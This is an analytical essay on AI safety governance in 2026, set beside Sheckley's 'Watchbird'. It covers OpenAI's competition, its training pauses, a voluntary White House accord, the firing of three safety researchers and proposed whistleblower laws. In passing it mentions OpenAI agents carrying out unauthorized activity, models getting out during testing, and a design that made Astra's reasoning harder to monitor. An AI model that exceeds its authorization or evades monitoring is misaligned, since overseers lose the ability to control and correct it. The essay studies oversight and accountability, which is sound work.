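OpenAI faced strong competition. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that the company had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its competitors' releases. OpenAI presented the model as better than Anthropic's most advanced ones. In November it advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost, and charged 20 percent less for it than for GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). This doesn't prove that competition caused the executives' answer to the two employees, but it does show that a late model would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. That makes the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced the day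 before the company's developer conference, more impressive.

Developers also have serious arguments for moving quickly, since delay can withhold real benefits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from using it to fix security holes while AI-aided attacks were increasing. Like the official's argument at the first meeting, this supports releasing something useful soon, but not skipping the monitoring. Monitoring the tests properly would have required about a fifth more computing, and OpenAI lost weeks of training because of the breach.

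The other argument is that a careful developer who slows down just gives the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic once pledged to pause if its models outpaced its safety measures. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026, arguing that stopping while rivals raced ahead would leave the world less safe, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. The argument may well be right about some rivals, but every developer can make it about the others, and they can't all be more careful than their rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require one. Anthropic had recently disclosed a similar incident, which makes that claim seem too confident.

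The heads of these companies say they would rather slow down together. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh take this as evidence of a coordination problem. In September, Amodei publicly called for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

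OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence against the view that no company can slow down alone. It paused while its competitors carried on, and still released a model in September that it considered the best available. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI began them only after its models had got out, so they show little about whether it could stay competitive after a long one.

### An accord instead of an order

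The US government played a much smaller part in 2026 than the government does in "Watchbird". When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

On 29 September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. The signatories made four commitments, including one to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and in practice the companies police themselves. Koch and his co-authors object that under a voluntary scheme a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". They help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Two days after the signing, however, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over information shared outside the company.

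Outside scrutiny has still helped. KSL reports that in October two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Nobody in "Watchbird" has the job of looking for faults from outside, and the government could hardly have done it well because it had ordered the machines itself.

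Because OpenAI set its own pace, it could cancel a model that worried its researchers, but it could also overrule two employees to keep to a schedule. No accord existed then to give those employees anyone else to tell. OpenAI also has less of an excuse than Monroe's president, who could blame the government, because nobody had ordered OpenAI to hurry its tests. By late August, the attorney general of Alabama had subpoenaed the company about the breach.

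## Three dismissed researchers and the protection of whistleblowers

The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring did so in internal e-mails. A later dispute at OpenAI concerns what safety staff may tell outsiders. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Twenty members of Congress have since called them "apparent whistleblowers". A whistleblower is a member of an organization who reports a danger or wrong to someone able to act on it, often at personal risk. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about most of the facts that would determine whether the three fit that description.

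### The charge and the denials

The three researchers' roles are not in dispute. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI asked to audit the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

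In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) adds that the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company has not said publicly what any of the three did.

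The researchers had replied the day before in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The letter and their posts on X explain each case separately:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job.
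- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking any. He had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes down. He says board members and senior executives knew of this work.
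- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Later in October, a Wall Street Journal account, summarized in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), gave more detail. According to that account, the inquiry began with a press article about Astra, which described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. In September its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the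 safety group Redwood Research, and found that some chats with him used disappearing messages. The three say that they were not the source of the article, do not know who was, and had no motive, because the article damaged their own work on monitorability.

Disappearing messages look bad but prove little, since they leave OpenAI with no text to show and the researchers with no easy way to clear themselves. Redwood was one of the two groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the breach, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Discussing the breach with Greenblatt might therefore have been proper, though discussing Astra's design might not have been.

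### Why a company guards its secrets

OpenAI had good reasons to worry about leaks. The Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room. A rival that learns how a model works can copy it without paying for the research, and a published security flaw can help attackers before the company fixes it. Secrecy can also serve safety, since a thief who steals a model as capable as Astra could run it without OpenAI's safeguards.

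These are reasons to have strict rules about what staff may share and with whom. Koch and his co-authors think OpenAI contradicted itself by promising evaluators access and then reportedly firing people for sharing information with them. The two could be consistent if OpenAI wanted evaluators to get information only through approved channels, but then its staff would need to know what those channels are. The three dismissed researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

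OpenAI replies that the researchers broke "clear policies". In an internal memo it gave to NPR, however, the company "strongly" agrees with the recommendations in their letter, one of which is to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI would hardly need to do this if its policies were already clear on that point. Its position on METR is also unclear. It did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of it.

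The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. The company could have proof that it is keeping private, as employers often do. The researchers' complaint about procedure is stronger than their claim that the reasons were a pretext. If OpenAI really gave them no details and nothing in writing, they had no proper chance to answer, and their former colleagues cannot tell what to avoid.

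### The letter from Congress

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They wanted answers to the letter's 11 sets of questions by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer, though it may have sent one privately.

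Casar had already written to OpenAI on 10 August about the summer's security incidents, and he got a reply on 31 August. Casar (2026) called that reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. The October letter adds that the reply left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, so Casar cannot compel a better answer.

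The lawmakers' word "whistleblowers" doesn't quite fit the researchers' own story. Korbak says he was doing the job OpenAI had given him, and does not claim to have reported wrongdoing to METR. A researcher who secretly told outsiders about a design that made Astra harder to monitor, in order to warn people, would be much closer to a whistleblower. That is roughly what OpenAI suspects, but all three deny leaking anything. By their own account, they are safety staff who lost their jobs for working closely with outsiders, which would still be serious because OpenAI had brought in those outsiders to check its work.

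### Earlier dissent at OpenAI

OpenAI has had disputes of this kind since at least April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left that year and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a former employee to criticize the company. By refusing, he risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few employees could afford to risk that much, and those who signed would have had to stay quiet for life.

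In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because these protect people who report illegal activity, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. That August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI about its agreements. Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post article in which employees said that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety protocols for the launch of its model GPT-4o. Staff were complaining about deployment pressure two years before the Hugging Face breach.

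A case from January 2026 shows how hard it is to establish why a company fired someone. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), by the campaign group Demand Progress, draws on the Wall Street Journal and identifies the product as an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The executive had warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with these concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing supports her account but doesn't prove retaliation, since a company may discover real misconduct by someone who has just complained.

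### Leaving or staying

Other people have left by choice. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

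On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow them. The three dismissed researchers published their letter the same day, with nearly the opposite advice. They asked their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission, which is much easier to do from inside.

There is a good case for leaving. A safety researcher who stays lends the company skill and a reputation for caution, even if executives overrule their warnings. One who leaves can speak more freely, unless bound by a non-disparagement agreement, and the public may listen. NPR reports that the Anthropic resignation caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside the AI field. But a researcher can resign from a company only once, and the tenth resignation will probably get less attention than the first.

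The case for staying is that insiders see problems first and can sometimes act on them. The researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra got its release cancelled, and they could not have tested the model from outside. If the most worried people all leave, less worried people will run the tests. Staff can also object publicly without resigning. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for slower development. The signers included 394 OpenAI employees, and the company could hardly dismiss that many people as quickly as it dismissed three.

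Staying makes the most sense for people whose findings can still stop a release, and less for someone whom executives have already overruled about a specific danger. In both situations, the case for staying depends on employees being able to object without losing their jobs, which whistleblower laws are meant to protect.

### What the law would protect

The United States has no general whistleblower law. A federal statute protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but the rules for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues add that most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of broken laws. An OpenAI employee who had told a government agency in June that a model might escape from its tests could not have been sure of protection.

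Grassley introduced a bill to change this in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to fire, demote, threaten or otherwise punish someone for reporting any of three things:

1. a violation of federal law in connection with AI,
2. a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security,
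3. a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI.

The employee's belief must be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be right. The bill also covers contractors and former employees. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress, and reports to a superior or anyone else in the company with authority to deal with the problem.

An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue in federal court if there was no decision within 180 days. A successful employee would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, so a company could not make a new employee give them up or agree in advance to private arbitration.

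The bill also borrows its burden of proof from the law that protects aviation whistleblowers. Under that law, an employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Under this standard, OpenAI would have had to prove its version of the January case instead of just stating it.

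The bill would do less for Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Its list of people to whom an employee may safely report does not include METR, Redwood Research or journalists. The list makes sense from a company's point of view, since regulators are less likely than a private group to pass on trade secrets. But the three argue in their letter that safety staff depend on outside experts to work out how to handle the dangers they find. The bill would have protected the two employees from punishment for sending their e-mails, but it would not have made OpenAI's executives follow the advice in them.

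Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass every year. In August, Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. If the current Congress ends in January without enacting the proposal, its supporters will have to start again. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's version stronger and praise the draft only "to an extent". They want more protection than either offers.

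California's existing law, SB 53, sets a much higher bar. It protects a warning only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Critics also say late amendments narrowed the law. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary programmer who found a problem by chance might have no protection.

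### Would these rules have helped Gelsen?

A watchbird would count as artificial intelligence under the Senate bill, which includes systems that learn from experience. The bill would protect Gelsen much less, because he heads his company and has no boss to punish him. The one serious threat he receives is the charge of treason from the President, and the bill restrains only employers.

Gelsen's warning at the first meeting would not qualify either. He reports no broken law, and a "moral danger" is not specific. He comes closest to qualifying when he speaks to a government representative, because the bill protects reports to regulatory officials. But that official had come to order the watchbirds, and Gelsen never takes his doubts to anyone outside the room who might have stopped them. SB 53 would not help him, because its threshold is 50 casualties and he predicts none.

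Macintyre, Gelsen's chief engineer, would have a much better case. He is an employee, and he tells Gelsen that a watchbird has knocked out a slaughterhouse worker. Suppose he had added a short memo saying that the watchbirds now counted butchery as murder, that they were sharing this definition with one another, and that it also fitted a surgeon making an incision. That is a substantial and specific danger, and the bill would protect the memo because Gelsen is his superior. Gelsen's actual response, telling the packers to mechanize, would then look very much like a failure to respond appropriately. The bill would also have protected Macintyre if he had taken the same memo to Congress.

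Macintyre would have had more trouble under SB 53. One stunned worker falls far short of 50 deaths or injuries, so he would have had to argue that the definition would keep broadening. He would have been right, but he had little evidence at the time.

Even the Senate bill might have protected Macintyre's job without protecting anyone from the watchbirds. If Gelsen had fired him, he might have had to wait 180 days before he could sue, and the watchbirds get out of control within weeks. Such a law helps mainly by making people less afraid to speak early, but Macintyre keeps quiet because he has no attitude about the watchbird, not because he is afraid.

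Gelsen is a doubting executive, not a whistleblower. He talks of getting out of watchbird, but he neither leaves nor makes a specific objection while he stays. Among people at AI developers, he most resembles chief executives such as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who say that development should slow down but keep developing. They have done better than he did, because they have said so in public, and Altman's company has cancelled a model. They also have more freedom than Gelsen, who was under a presidential order. But like him, they have companies to run and can tell themselves that stopping alone would change little. The two employees who wrote the e-mails have no counterpart in "Watchbird", though Macintyre could have been one if Sheckley had given him an opinion about watchbird.
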